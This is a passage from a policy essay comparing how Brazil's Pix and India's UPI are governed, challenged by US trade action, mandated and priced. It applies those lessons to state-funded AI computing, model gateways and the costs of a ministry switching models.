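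In June 2020, less than five months before Pix opened, the BCB suspended WhatsApp's payment service by ordering Visa and Mastercard, whose networks carried the payments, to stop processing them. The competition authority lifted its own suspension within about a week, but the BCB didn't approve the service until March 2021, and people couldn't use it again until about six months after Pix opened. According to Musat, WhatsApp alleged at the time that the BCB was worried about a competitor to Pix. Meta has made a related complaint about payments to businesses, according to *Fintech regulation and digital sovereignty*, an analysis by CITP, a British research centre on trade policy.

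The BCB had a good reason to be careful, because most Brazilians with a phone already used WhatsApp and its payment service could have become dominant within months. A regulator with no payment system of its own might also have suspended the service. But the competition authority, which had no such system, changed its mind in a week. This is some evidence against the BCB, but it is far from conclusive, because the competition authority was deciding whether to use an emergency power, while the BCB was deciding whether the service met its rules for payment systems.

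The BCB may have acted to protect both competition and Pix, since it saw Pix as the way to get competition. If so, asking for its "real" motive won't settle much. Because the BCB both ran Pix and regulated payments, outsiders could not have told a fair decision from a self-interested one. The BCB could have reduced suspicion by letting another authority decide, or by publishing in advance the conditions WhatsApp had to meet and a date for the decision.

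India's experience suggests that separating the operator from the regulator doesn't guarantee faster treatment. WhatsApp began testing UPI payments with a limited group in February 2018 and received permission for a wider launch only in November 2020, at first for 20 million users. The RBI's rules on storing payment data in India were one reason for the wait. Still, WhatsApp was asking to join UPI, so nobody could accuse NPCI of keeping a rival system off the market until its own was ready.

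### The American case against Pix

The conflict-of-interest argument became a matter of trade policy in July 2025. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation of Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government act against foreign practices that it finds unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden American commerce. USTR's opening notice refers to practices that may harm American companies in "digital trade and electronic payment services". Alisha Chhangani of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that the notice didn't name Pix. USTR's determination in June 2026 mentioned Pix more than twenty times. Chhangani thinks this may be the first Section 301 case to treat a country's domestic payment system as a trade problem.

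On 1 June 2026, USTR (2026) found against Brazil on six grounds: digital trade and electronic payments, preferential tariffs for Mexico and India, weak enforcement against corruption, poor protection of intellectual property, restrictions on American ethanol, and illegal deforestation. The first ground covered both Pix and Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. On payments, USTR found that Brazil had "unfairly disadvantaged U.S. companies engaged in competing electronic payment services", including through policies that favour a "national champion". In July, USTR's *Fact Sheet* identified that champion as Pix.

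The formal notice had more detail. Justen (2026), a Brazilian legal commentary, lists the four rules to which USTR objected:

- Institutions with more than 500,000 active accounts must take part.
- Their apps must show Pix on the main screen, at least as prominently as any other way to pay or transfer money.
- Individuals must be able to use Pix free of charge.
- The BCB limits what institutions may charge businesses.

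USTR considered these rules together with the BCB's dual role as operator and regulator of Pix. In its view, the BCB had a conflict of interest without adequate procedural safeguards, and the rules were evidence that it was using its regulatory power to help its own system.

The Government of Brazil's reply of 1 July, *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026), argues that USTR confused a policy disagreement with a violation. None of the rules depends on a company's nationality. Most participants joined voluntarily, and foreign firms can take part on the same terms as Brazilian ones. Google Pay had been the largest payment initiator, and Visa had permission to operate within Pix. Brazil also points to FedNow, an instant payment system that the US Federal Reserve runs while regulating many of the banks that use it.

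Two of these points are weaker than they look. Payment initiators handle only a tiny share of Pix payments, so even the largest of them is a small part of the system. FedNow shows that a central bank can reasonably both operate and regulate a payment system, but American banks choose whether to join it, and it competes with a private instant payment system owned by large banks. Brazil concedes that the two systems aren't identical. The comparison answers USTR's objection to the dual role but doesn't justify the four rules, which must be defended on their merits.

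Brazil's strongest argument about harm is that USTR had identified no American company that Brazil excluded from Pix or the payments market, and had said only that American firms bore costs and had to promote a competitor. Requiring a bank to show Pix as prominently as its other payment options is also a fairly mild form of favouritism. Whether the rules were justified as a way to build the network is a separate question, which arises for any public system that needs users.

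Melinda St. Louis of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, defended Pix at USTR's hearing on 6 July. In *Written Testimony of Melinda St Louis* (St. Louis, 2026), she compares Pix to roads, electricity grids and currency, and objects that USTR considered what it had cost American companies but ignored its benefits to Brazilians. She also repeats the point about Google being the largest initiator, but her repeating it does not strengthen it.

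She also doubted that the investigation was really about trade. It began just after President Trump threatened Brazil with a 50 per cent tariff in a letter that complained about the prosecution of his ally Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's former president. American courts later struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and St. Louis suspected that Section 301 was a way to bring them back. The timing fits her suspicion. *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026), from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the action the first major Section 301 tariff on a single country since those tariffs fell in February 2026. American business was not united behind her view, however, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported the finding that some of the Brazilian practices were unreasonable or discriminatory.

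*What Brazil's Pix Reveals About WTO Rules for the Platform Economy* (ProMarket, 2025) makes a more careful legal criticism of Pix. It distinguishes a payment system's infrastructure from its scheme, meaning the rules on who takes part, what they charge and what customers see. A state monopoly over infrastructure is fairly easy to defend under world trade rules if private applications can use it freely. Pix is harder to defend because the BCB also controls the scheme. On this view, Brazil could keep the directory and the settlement system at the BCB and move some of the rule-writing elsewhere. That would slow changes, since the BCB could no longer order a change and build it at once.

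USTR announced its decision on 15 July, after a hearing with 77 witnesses. A 25 per cent tariff on certain Brazilian goods took effect on 22 July, with exemptions including beef, orange juice, aircraft and energy products. In a statement that day (USTR, 2026), the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained about online speech, corruption and illegal logging, but didn't mention Pix. USTR has not said how much of the tariff, if any, it would drop in return for changes to Pix alone. Because USTR opened the case, judged it and chose the penalty, its findings are better read as one side's case than as an independent ruling.

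Brazil's government has emphasized Pix much more. *Trump Weaponizes Tariffs Against PIX, Brazil's Instant Payment System* (Panamerican Dispatch, 2026) reports that President Lula's social media accounts carried the message "Nobody is going to change our Pix" two days after the decision. Pix is very popular and 2026 was an election year, so Lula had good reason to prefer a fight about Pix to one about deforestation.

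The dispute continues. On 25 November, USTR proposed a 10 per cent tariff on finished Brazilian aircraft and higher duties on some sugar. Greer said this was meant to "help bring Brazil to the table", according to Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026). Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026) reports that Brazil called the proposal an attempt to force changes to its rules on Pix and other matters, and refused to give way. A hearing will follow on 14 January 2027.

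India hasn't faced a Section 301 case over UPI, but its division of roles has not prevented US trade complaints. ProMarket's *The Political Economy of Brazil's Pix Payment System* (2025) notes that USTR listed India's public payment services among foreign trade barriers in 2025. According to the Atlantic Council, USTR's 2026 list objects to the rules on participating in UPI and the treatment of RuPay. Separating the operator from the regulator helps a government answer charges of conflict of interest, but it is unlikely to stop complaints from companies that lose business.

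### Who controls public AI

Public AI has the same four roles, plus two that matter less in payments. Somebody has to fund it every year, because computing power is expensive, and somebody has to choose what to buy and who gets it. The table shows who fills each role in three programmes.

| | IndiaAI Mission | Brazil's AI plan | Apertus, Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds it | IT ministry, from the national budget | Largely the national science fund | Mainly federal money for universities and research |
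| Who operates it | A division of a company under the IT ministry | Science ministry and other public bodies | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre |
| Who decides what to buy or support | The same division and ministry | The ministries and agencies in charge of each project | The institutions themselves |
| Who regulates AI or its use of data | IT ministry, data-protection board, sector regulators | Data-protection agency, sector regulators | Data-protection commissioner, sector regulators |

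In India, the IT ministry helps run, fund and regulate state AI infrastructure. The IndiaAI Mission and Bhashini, a translation service, are both divisions of Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company under the ministry. The mission contracts with private data centres for GPUs and, with the ministry, decides which developers receive subsidised time on them. Government departments are important users of Bhashini. The ministry also administers the main laws on online services and personal data, and in November 2025 it published India's guidelines on governing AI. The mission's budget pays for the AI Safety Institute, which is supposed to study the risks of models like those the mission supports.

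Digital India Corporation and NPCI are both section 8 companies, so NPCI's distance from the government can't come from its legal form. NPCI has many more shareholders than Digital India Corporation and is subject to more outside regulation. The IT ministry's secretary has one of the six votes on the Payments Regulatory Board. No comparable board separates the ministry from the IndiaAI Mission, although the RBI can regulate how banks use AI and the courts can review the ministry's actions.

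Brazil put every role in payments under one institution but intended to divide those roles in AI. The science ministry coordinates the national AI plan, and one of its laboratories runs Santos Dumont, a research supercomputer that the plan expands. But the AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 gave the job of coordinating AI regulation to the data-protection agency, which isn't part of that ministry. India did the opposite, dividing the roles in payments and combining them in AI, so neither government seems to have copied its own payment system when deciding who should control public AI.

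How much it matters who regulates the system depends on what the government provides. With a computing pool, the main danger is favouritism in choosing suppliers and recipients. An auditor can catch much of it by comparing prices and checking how many computing hours each recipient got. A foundation model is harder to audit because people disagree about what a good answer is. If the ministry that paid for the model also chooses the tests and publishes the results, a disappointing model can easily appear successful.

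Ministers also care how a model's answers portray them, a problem that payment systems don't have. In February 2024, India's deputy IT minister accused Google of breaking the law over its Gemini chatbot's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Within days the ministry told companies to get its permission before releasing unreliable or insufficiently tested models in India, but it dropped that requirement two weeks later. Google could wait out the dispute, but a developer that gets its computing time from the same ministry would have much more to lose and might adjust its model without being asked.

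None of the three programmes has a body like a central bank, with legal protection from ministers, expert permanent staff and its own income. The two Swiss universities come closest, with legal autonomy, their own researchers and funding that parliament plans four years at a time. They have no power to regulate anybody, so they don't have the BCB's conflict of interest. They do depend on government money, though, and if it stopped they could keep the published version of Apertus available but could not train its successor.

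A central bank funds itself by issuing currency and holding assets. In 2025 the RBI paid the Indian government a surplus of about ₹2.7 trillion, about 26 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. NPCI is much smaller but can cover its costs by charging its members. An AI agency that had to ask ministers for new chips and training runs every year or two would still depend on them, even if it were independent by law. Funding it for several years at a time would help, as would a rule that ministers can't attach conditions about individual models.

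A government could instead adopt NPCI's solution and let the users own the operator. But the members of a computing pool would compete for the same GPUs, a problem NPCI doesn't face. If universities and start-ups owned the operator, they would decide on one another's applications and on those of outsiders who wanted the same chips. The operator would need independent reviewers, like those research funders already use.

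Shared ownership suits a gateway to AI models better, since its members would want it to reach as many applications as possible. But NPCI had 56 bank shareholders by 2016, while only a handful of companies may have models worth offering. Two or three of them could control the board and set entry terms that keep out newcomers. Application developers and public users would need enough votes to stop them, and the regulator would have to be separate from the ministry that finances the models.

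Governments that build public AI could also draw complaints from Washington, as Brazil did, because most of the leading models come from American companies. If a ministry funded a national model, regulated its foreign competitors and required official websites to display the national model prominently, USTR could make almost the same complaint that it made about Pix. A computing pool is less likely to provoke a complaint, because its largest purchases are often American-designed chips.

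## Who must connect and who may

One of the rules that USTR attacked obliges large institutions to offer Pix. India has no such rule for banks, yet more than 650 of them had joined UPI by 2025. The words "open" and "interoperable", which people tend to use for both systems, have different meanings, and neither implies that anybody has to join.

Participation is compulsory if a firm has to join. Access is open if any firm that meets published conditions may join on fair terms. A system is technically interoperable if the firms in it can exchange messages and money, however few they are. Brazil's boleto, a payment slip that banks have offered since 1993, worked well between the banks that used it. But *Instant Payment Systems and Competition for Deposits* (Sarkisyan, 2023) reports that only 114 banks, about 15 per cent of the total, offered it.

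Brazilian law called for open access and interoperability years before Pix. Ferreira, in *Arranjo Pix*, traces both requirements to the payments law of 2013. In 2020 the BCB added Pix, which reached every kind of account, and required the largest institutions to use it.

### Brazil's duty to offer Pix and to show it

The Central Bank of Brazil's resolution of August 2020 requires banks and payment institutions with more than 500,000 active accounts to join Pix. Current, savings and prepaid accounts all count, and an account is active until it is closed. An institution that grows past the threshold has 90 days to apply. Smaller institutions may join, and may leave with 90 days' notice, but those above the threshold can't leave.

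A reluctant bank could comply by hiding Pix at the bottom of a menu, which is why the BCB also requires apps to show it as prominently as other ways to pay. Banco Central do Brasil's *Requisitos mínimos para a experiência do usuário* (2025) sets out the details:

- Pix must be on the login screen or the one right after it.
- If the login screen offers any payment function, it must offer Pix too.
- The app must accept a Pix key, a QR code, a pasted payment code and manually typed account details.
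- Security checks may not demand more steps from the user than the bank's other payment methods do.

The last rule stops banks from citing safety as a reason to make Pix tedious to use. Similarly, shops may not show the Pix logo on their signs smaller than the logos of other payment methods they accept.

Small institutions could join Pix more easily. Under the original rules, a payment company without a BCB licence could join with R$1 million in capital and a contract with a larger participant, which settled its payments and checked that it followed the rules. Because the larger firm might also be a competitor, the BCB required it to treat all such clients equally, ask only for the information it needed, use that information for nothing else, and give 90 days' notice before dropping a client. The BCB has since closed this route to unlicensed companies.

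### India's route through a sponsor bank

An Indian third-party app also depends on a larger firm, its sponsor bank, so a start-up must persuade a bank to sponsor it and get NPCI's approval. Banks have had good reason to agree. The Center for Financial Inclusion's *Who Pays for Instant Payments* (2025) notes that the apps acquire the customers and process most UPI transactions. Sponsorship also let foreign-owned apps such as Google Pay and PhonePe join UPI early. The Atlantic Council's *Fast payments in action* describes the treatment of global technology companies as a key difference between the two systems, with Brazil much more restrictive. India's policy strongly affected which apps came to dominate.

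Depending on a sponsor is risky. In March 2020 the RBI took control of the failing Yes Bank, then PhonePe's only sponsor. PhonePe's users lost UPI for about a day, until the company moved to ICICI Bank. Large apps now use several sponsors. The episode also shows that changing suppliers is easy when the messages and expected results are the same everywhere.

Companies still disputed access even when their systems were technically interoperable. In January 2017, ICICI blocked UPI payments that its customers made through PhonePe, citing security, and each company accused the other of breaking UPI's rules. The payments resumed only after NPCI intervened.

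India has no equivalent of Brazil's 500,000-account rule, but its adoption of UPI was less voluntary than it first appears. In October 2020 the RBI barred payment companies from launching new QR codes that worked only with their own apps, and gave them until March 2022 to replace the old ones. A grocer can therefore display a single code that works with every UPI app. Since 2020, tax rules have also required businesses with annual sales above ₹500 million to accept UPI. The government also owned the banks that held most of the country's deposits, so it could press them to join without a formal rule.

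### Did the mandate work?

Pix had 34 million individual users in December 2020, its second month, according to Banco Central do Brasil (BCB). *Central banks, the monetary system and public payment infrastructures* (2022), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that 67 per cent of Brazilian adults had signed up in little over a year. It lists two key factors in this growth: the compulsory participation of large banks and the BCB's dual role as operator and rule-writer.

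That is an informed judgement, but nobody has measured the effect of the mandate separately. The rule covered every large bank from the first day, so there are no exempt large banks to compare them with. Pix carried about 200 million payments in the last weeks of 2020, far more than UPI did in its entire first year. But Pix started four years later, when smartphones were more common, and during a pandemic. Zetta's *Pix*, a study by an association of Brazilian financial technology companies, discounts the pandemic as an explanation because growth in other countries' instant payment systems slowed at the time. That is a fair point, but it doesn't address the other differences.

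About 95 per cent of early participants joined by choice. The BCB counted 742 institutions in December 2020, and Sarkisyan gives the number of obliged banks as 36 in one passage and 38 in another. The rule probably influenced the volunteers too, because a small credit cooperative gains far more from a system that lets its members pay the biggest banks' customers than from one those banks ignore. The big banks had an incentive to stay out, since people chose them partly for their existing reach.

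Mexico shows that requiring banks to offer a payment system doesn't ensure that people use it. Its central bank launched CoDi, a phone payment system, in 2019 and required banks with more than 3,000 accounts to offer it. Zetta reports that CoDi carried only about 4.2 million payments in 2024 and that at most 3.4 per cent of adults used it. Customers had to enrol separately for CoDi, while Pix users could start from the bank app they already had.

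Changes within Pix give mixed evidence too. Tap-to-pay is optional for institutions and accounted for 1.2 million of the 7.8 billion Pix payments in December 2025. The BCB blames this partly on how few apps offer it, but also on low awareness and the lack of iPhone support. In October 2024 the BCB began requiring institutions to let customers schedule repeated payments. The number of scheduled payments rose by 56 per cent in 2025, but it had risen by 55 per cent the year before, so the requirement made no obvious difference.

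The evidence on how Pix affected small banks is better. Before Pix, large banks paid lower interest than small banks but were more convenient, with an average of 2,064 regional offices against 52. *Digital Payments and Monetary Policy* (2026) predicts that as people use less cash, they will depend less on branches, so banks with few branches will be able to compete better.

Sarkisyan tested this with monthly data on Pix payments and bank deposits in Brazilian municipalities. Pix might have spread fastest where banks already competed, which would make a simple comparison misleading. Sarkisyan therefore used the fact that some municipalities had relaxed their COVID-19 restrictions by September 2020 and others hadn't. People in places with looser restrictions were shopping more when Pix opened in November, so they adopted it faster for a reason that had little to do with their banks. Sarkisyan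 then compared how deposits changed between October and November.

Small banks gained deposits relative to large ones. Sarkisyan measured concentration by adding up the squares of the banks' market shares, which gives 0.20 for five equal banks and about 0.17 for six. An extra $200 in Pix payments per resident reduced concentration by about that difference within five months. When Pix use doubled, small banks also cut their deposit rates by about 0.14 percentage points relative to large banks. This suggests that customers had come to value accounts at small banks more, since these banks gained deposits while lowering their relative interest rates.

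Sarkisyan (2025), a later version of the study, finds that most of the gain was in time deposits, which customers lock up for a fixed period. The estimated effect on them is about nine times the effect on current accounts, and savings accounts show no clear change. A payment system can increase time deposits because a small bank's higher interest is more attractive when customers can easily move money in and out. The later version also finds that the boleto had generally worked against small banks, whose savings deposits fell sharply relative to those of large banks, although their time deposits rose. Evidently, a payment system that only some banks offer can strengthen the banks that are already ahead.

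The method assumes that the relaxed restrictions affected deposits in November only through Pix, which may not be quite true. The government had paid emergency aid to tens of millions of people through accounts at Caixa, a large state bank. If recipients spent it faster where shops had reopened, deposits would have left Caixa even without Pix. Sarkisyan defines a large bank as one with more than 50 million depositors, so many "small" banks in the study were big enough to fall under the mandate. The results are good evidence that a payment system with nearly universal membership helps smaller banks, but they can't show how many banks would have joined without the rule.

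### What connecting would mean in AI

A payment system is of little use until others join. Each large bank that joined Pix brought millions of people whom everyone else could then pay. A translation model is useful to its first user, so there is much less reason to mandate participation. If a government required an AI company to offer its model through a public gateway, buyers would have one more option, but the other models would work no better than before.

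A requirement to connect would also be harder to enforce on AI companies than on banks. A bank with millions of Brazilian depositors can't easily leave Brazil, but a foreign AI company might withdraw from a small country if joining cost more than the country's business was worth.

A gateway needs both applications and models, but a government can attract both by buying its own AI services through the gateway, without compelling any private company to join. The better argument for common rules in AI is that they make it easier to leave a supplier, which keeps suppliers competing on price and quality.

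The request format is the easiest thing to standardise. A request is a structured message in which an application sends a model instructions, the user's text and settings such as the maximum length of the answer. Software companies have already largely settled on OpenAI's format without government involvement. By 2025, Google and Anthropic accepted requests in it, as did vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models.

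These substitutes are imperfect. Anthropic's documentation in 2025 recommended its OpenAI-compatible interface mainly for testing and comparison, and warned that it ignored some settings, including one that many applications rely on to make a model's output follow an exact structure. A company that controls a format can also abandon it. OpenAI told developers in 2025 that it would shut down its Assistants interface in August 2026, so anyone who had built on it had to rewrite part of their software.

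A public standard could provide more stability, but a fixed format may not suit models that gain new abilities every few months. Pix has a sensible compromise for the software connection between businesses and their banks. A bank that offers the standard functions must do so through the BCB's interface, but it may add other functions through its own. An AI gateway could work the same way, with a standard interface for text requests that suppliers are free to extend. However, an application that uses a supplier's extra functions is tied to that supplier again, and this risk is greater than in payments because developers may want those functions most.

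Another standard, the Model Context Protocol, covers the connection between a model and outside tools or databases. Anthropic published it in November 2024, OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and a foundation now maintains it. If a ministry connects its land records to one model this way, it shouldn't have to build a new connection for the next, though the two models may not use the records equally well.

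Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers in 2025 and found that only 11 per cent had changed model suppliers in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on models had fallen from 50 to 25 per cent since 2023. Companies may be giving new projects to different suppliers while leaving old ones alone, which would explain both findings. If so, switching costs would be most serious for governments, which often keep the same application for many years.

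Published weights let anyone with a copy and enough computing power keep running a model after its supplier withdraws or changes it, a protection that a gateway can't offer. A government could reasonably require developers to publish the weights of models whose training it has paid for. Forcing every company to publish would be much more drastic, because publication can't be undone if a model turns out to be dangerous, and companies would have less reason to invest. Even for subsidised models, a government would need a safety test before release and the right to refuse publication.

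A government with idle GPUs or an unpopular national model will be tempted to order its departments to use them, which would provide steady demand and users who report mistakes. Such an order is riskier than the BCB's requirement that banks offer Pix. Bank customers could still pay by card, and the grocer received the same Pix payment whichever bank sent it. A department that must use a weak model may give wrong answers to thousands of people, who can't go to another department instead. A duty to offer a shared translation service alongside human help is easier to defend than a duty to replace what already works. A duty to test the public model and publish the comparison would be safer still, because departments could decline to use the model if it did poorly.

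### A ministry changes models

Suppose a labour ministry receives 20,000 complaints a month. A commercial model assigns each complaint to one of 40 offices and drafts a reply. The ministry wants to switch to a public model that accepts the same request format.

Switching an application to a new model may take developers an afternoon, because they change the web address, the password and the name of the model. The application may still fail when it sends the new model a complaint. The old model returned only an office number, as instructed, but the new one adds a polite sentence that the ministry's software can't read.

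Once the developers have fixed this, they need to know how well the new model works. They have 1,000 old complaints that staff assigned to the right offices. The commercial model got 940 right, and the public model gets 900 with the same instructions.

The ministry had spent months adjusting those instructions to suit the old model, and the new model responds differently. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that trivial changes to a prompt's layout, such as spacing and punctuation, could change one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The best layout for one model was often not the best for another. Newer models are probably less fragile, but it would be rash to assume, without testing, that instructions written for one model will work on another.

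| Part of the application | What happens in the move |
|---|---|
| Request format | Carries over, except for settings that the new model doesn't support |
| Connections to the ministry's databases | Carry over if they follow a common standard |
| Instructions | The text carries over, but it may have a different effect |
| Extra training on the ministry's data | Lost; the ministry can repeat it if it kept the data |
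| Search index built with the old supplier's model | The ministry has to rebuild it if it can no longer use that model |
| Test cases | The ministry can use them again |
| Test results | No longer valid |

After two weeks of rewriting, the public model also gets 940 right, but the 60 complaints it gets wrong may not be the same 60 that the old model got wrong. If the two models share 25 errors, the public model gets 35 complaints wrong that the old one got right. At 20,000 complaints a month, that is 700 new mistakes and 700 corrections. If most of the new mistakes affect people who write in one minority language, that is a serious problem that the overall score won't show. Draft replies take longer to check because staff have to read them.

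The same trouble can arise even if the ministry stays with one supplier. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested how well the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 could tell whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, although the model's name and the request format stayed the same. Whichever supplier it chooses, the ministry should therefore insist on notice of changes and the right to keep using a fixed version for a time.

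A common interface makes it easier to compare the old model with the new one, because the application can send every complaint to both for a month before the ministry switches off the old one. Staff then need to read only the complaints that the two models route to different offices, which would be at least 1,400 out of 20,000 based on the figures above.

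## Who pays when the service is free to users

A ministry that runs two AI models side by side for a month pays for every complaint twice. Users of UPI never see a bill like that. A customer who sends a grocer ₹200 pays nothing for the service, and at the end of November 2026 neither did the grocer. But banks and apps still have to buy servers, fight fraud and answer complaints. To see who pays for this, it helps to keep three amounts apart:

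- the price to users, meaning shops as well as customers
- the money that the operator collects to cover its own costs
- the income of the banks, apps and other companies that serve users

NPCI, which operates UPI, charges its members, and in the year to March 2025 it had a surplus of about ₹15.5 billion on revenue of about ₹33 billion from all its payment systems. In the same period, the companies that connect shops and customers to UPI were asking the government for more money. India's argument over fees has mostly been about these companies' income, because NPCI could already cover its costs.

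### India's free years

Shops once paid for UPI through a merchant fee, officially the merchant discount rate (MDR), which is a percentage of each payment a shop receives. In August 2019 NPCI allowed banks to charge 0.30 per cent, according to a minister's reply in Free Press Journal's *UPI Digital Payments To Remain Free For Now, Centre Says*. The MDR for debit cards could reach 0.90 per cent, according to the Press Information Bureau.

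In January 2020 India's government set the fee for UPI and RuPay debit cards at zero. Section 10A of the payments law barred banks from charging either the payer or the recipient for payment methods that tax law requires large businesses to accept, so a business that had to accept UPI couldn't be charged for it.

The government began paying the companies itself in the financial year 2021–22, which started in April 2021. Its figures for these incentives, which covered both UPI and RuPay debit cards in the first three years, are below.

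| Financial year | Incentives |
|---|---|
| 2021–22 | ₹13.9 billion paid |
| 2022–23 | ₹22.1 billion paid |
| 2023–24 | ₹36.3 billion paid |
| 2024–25 | ₹15 billion planned, for UPI only |
| 2025–26 | ₹4.4 billion budgeted, later raised to ₹22 billion |
| 2026–27 | ₹20 billion budgeted |

The 2024–25 scheme paid 0.15 per cent on payments of up to ₹2,000 to small merchants, as Outlook Business' *Will UPI payments above 2000 cost more* explains. The companies would share 30 paise on the grocer's ₹200. The government held back a fifth of each bank's claim. It released half of that only if technical failures stayed below 0.75 per cent of payments, and the other half only if the bank's systems were running more than 99.5 per cent of the time.

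The subsidy fell well short of the cost. In an August 2022 discussion paper, the RBI estimated that the companies involved in a typical ₹800 merchant payment together spent about ₹2 on it. In 2023–24, the most generous year, about ₹33 billion of the incentives went to UPI, or roughly 40 paise for each of the approximately 79 billion UPI payments merchants received. The companies continued because free payments brought them customers to whom they could sell loans, insurance and advertising, and because banks also earn money from deposits.

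The subsidy was also unreliable. Business Standard's *Fintechs flag unpaid UPI incentives as MDR implementation faces delays* (2026) reports that in November 2026 payment companies were still waiting for six quarters' worth of incentives. Some had already recorded the money as income.

### A fee without a start date

In June 2025 India's finance ministry dismissed reports of a UPI fee as "completely false, baseless, and misleading", according to Goreja's *Baseless, false*. Fourteen months later it asked parliament to change Section 10A to make a fee possible. The lower house passed the change without discussion on 6 August 2026, and the upper house approved it on 10 August.

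The amendment left the ban on charges in place. Its text, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Lok Sabha clears bill allowing Centre to permit banks to levy charges* (2026), lets the government specify by notification which payment methods the ban covers. It also separates the ban from the duty to accept UPI, so a large business may now have to accept UPI and pay for it. Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman told the upper house that this was only an enabling provision and that "no MDR framework has been finalised", according to Prokerala's *Parliament passes Taxation Bill, Sitharaman says no fee on UPI transactions* (2026).

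The framework came five weeks later. On 14 September the government opened the way to charges above ₹2,000, and the next day NPCI set out the terms, which The Pioneer's *No MDR hike on UPI fee from October 15* (2026) lists:

- Merchants pay 0.4 per cent on payments above ₹2,000, up to a maximum of ₹300.
- Railways, telecoms, fuel and insurance pay a flat ₹5 per payment above ₹2,000.
- Mutual funds and stockbrokers pay 0.02 per cent, again up to ₹300.
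- Transfers between individuals stay free.

Merchants who receive less than ₹100,000 a month through QR codes are exempt.

Suppose a customer uses PhonePe to buy a ₹5,000 food mixer, and the shop pays a fee of ₹20. The customer's bank gets ₹8 of the fee, PhonePe gets ₹4, and PhonePe's sponsor bank gets ₹2. The other ₹6 goes to the payment gateway, the company that connects the shop to UPI and collects its payments. NPCI gets none of the fee.

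A shop pays nothing on a ₹2,000 sale but ₹8 on one of ₹2,001, because the percentage fee applies to the whole amount. The shop can save ₹12 on a ₹3,000 sale by asking the customer for two payments of ₹1,500. The ₹300 maximum lowers the rate on a ₹100,000 payment to 0.3 per cent.

Only about 4 per cent of merchant payments are above ₹2,000, but they make up 67 per cent of the value, according to Business Standard's *Higher-than-expected 40 bps UPI fee set to boost fintech earnings* (2026). Much of that value would qualify for the lower rates. The article still estimates possible revenue of ₹150–180 billion, at least seven times the incentive budget for 2026–27. That estimate assumes nobody splits bills or goes back to cash.

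NPCI planned to start charging on 15 October, but on 13 October its Steering Committee postponed the fee until "immediately post Diwali", on a date to be announced. Diwali fell on 8 November. Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026) reported that the fee was still not in force on 30 November, and NPCI had announced no new date.

Several Indian states vote in 2027, which gives the government a reason to delay the fee. Formally, the committee chooses the date, but an industry source told Business Standard that companies were "awaiting a final nod from the government". The price of UPI is evidently a political decision, even though banks own the company that runs it. Investors treat it as one too. Deccan Chronicle's *Paytm, Pine Labs Shares Tumble as UPI Transaction Fee Rollout Delayed* (2026) reports that shares in Paytm's parent company fell 10 per cent on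 19 November, when hopes of an early start faded.

### The arguments over the fee

Traders object that many shops have thin margins. A shop that makes 3 per cent on the ₹5,000 mixer earns ₹150, so a ₹20 fee takes 13 per cent of its profit. Retail associations called for a "No UPI Day" on 2 October, then withdrew the call after meeting Sitharaman. They got a delay and perhaps a wider exemption. Business Standard's *Festival breather* (2026) reports that the committee was considering exempting businesses with annual sales of up to ₹4 million, up from about ₹1.2 million under the original terms.

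*UPI 0.4% MDR Charge May Be Deferred To January 2027* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that traders also want to know how the fee applies when one merchant pays another. If a shop buys stock from a wholesaler through UPI and sells it to a customer through UPI, the fee could apply twice to the same goods.

The fee goes to companies rather than the treasury, so it isn't a tax in the usual sense, although opposition politicians call it one. Customers may still pay part of it through higher prices in shops. Gaurav Gogoi, a Congress party MP, argues in Prokerala's *Congress MPs say Parliament Standing Committee didn't discuss MDR charges* (2026) that the fee will hurt small Indian merchants and help big American corporations.

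The exemptions address some of the first complaint, and the second is partly right. PhonePe, which Walmart controls, and Google Pay start about three-quarters of UPI payments. If their share of larger payments is the same, they would together receive about 15 per cent of the revenue from the standard fee. Most of the rest would go to banks and gateways.

Congress is in an awkward position because five of its MPs, including Gogoi, sit on the finance committee that pressed in August for a tiered fee "without delay". The published minutes show no dissent, according to Prokerala's *5 Congress MPs, including P Chidambaram, supported MDR framework for UPI* (2026). Gogoi replies that the committee never saw the actual proposal. Both accounts can be true, since an MP can support a tiered fee and still think 0.4 per cent is too much.

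Sitharaman argues that the money will let banks and payment companies invest in infrastructure and security, which helps every user. The companies add that regulation and AI-assisted attacks have raised their costs, and that they would rather collect fees than depend on subsidies. In March 2025 their association, the Payments Council of India, estimated that maintaining and expanding UPI costs about ₹100 billion a year. UPI's monthly payments have grown by about a third since then. If costs grew as fast, the fee would more than cover them.

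That figure comes from the companies that would receive the money. The new rate is also higher than the 0.30 per cent that NPCI allowed in 2019 and the 0.25 per cent that investors had expected. Six quarters of unpaid subsidies are a good argument for a fee, but they don't show that it should be 0.4 per cent, or that the largest share should go to the customer's bank, which already has their deposits.

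### Brazil charged businesses from the start

When Pix opened in 2020, the BCB made it free for individuals and let institutions charge businesses. Someone who sells through a personal account can lose the exemption, for example by receiving more than 30 payments a month.

The BCB also charges the institutions, and at launch it set the rate at one centavo for every ten payments. The 56 billion payments its settlement system processed in 2024 would bring in R$56 million at that rate, or about $10 million. In its 2022 bulletin on Pix, the Bank for International Settlements put the average cost to merchants at 0.22 per cent of the payment, against more than 1 per cent for debit cards and 2.2 per cent for credit cards. A shop that sells the same food mixer for R$320 would therefore pay about 70 centavos, of which the BCB's charge is a tenth of one centavo.

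| | UPI since 2020 | UPI under the new fee | Pix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Shops pay | Nothing | 0.4% above ₹2,000, with exceptions | 0.22% on average in 2022 |
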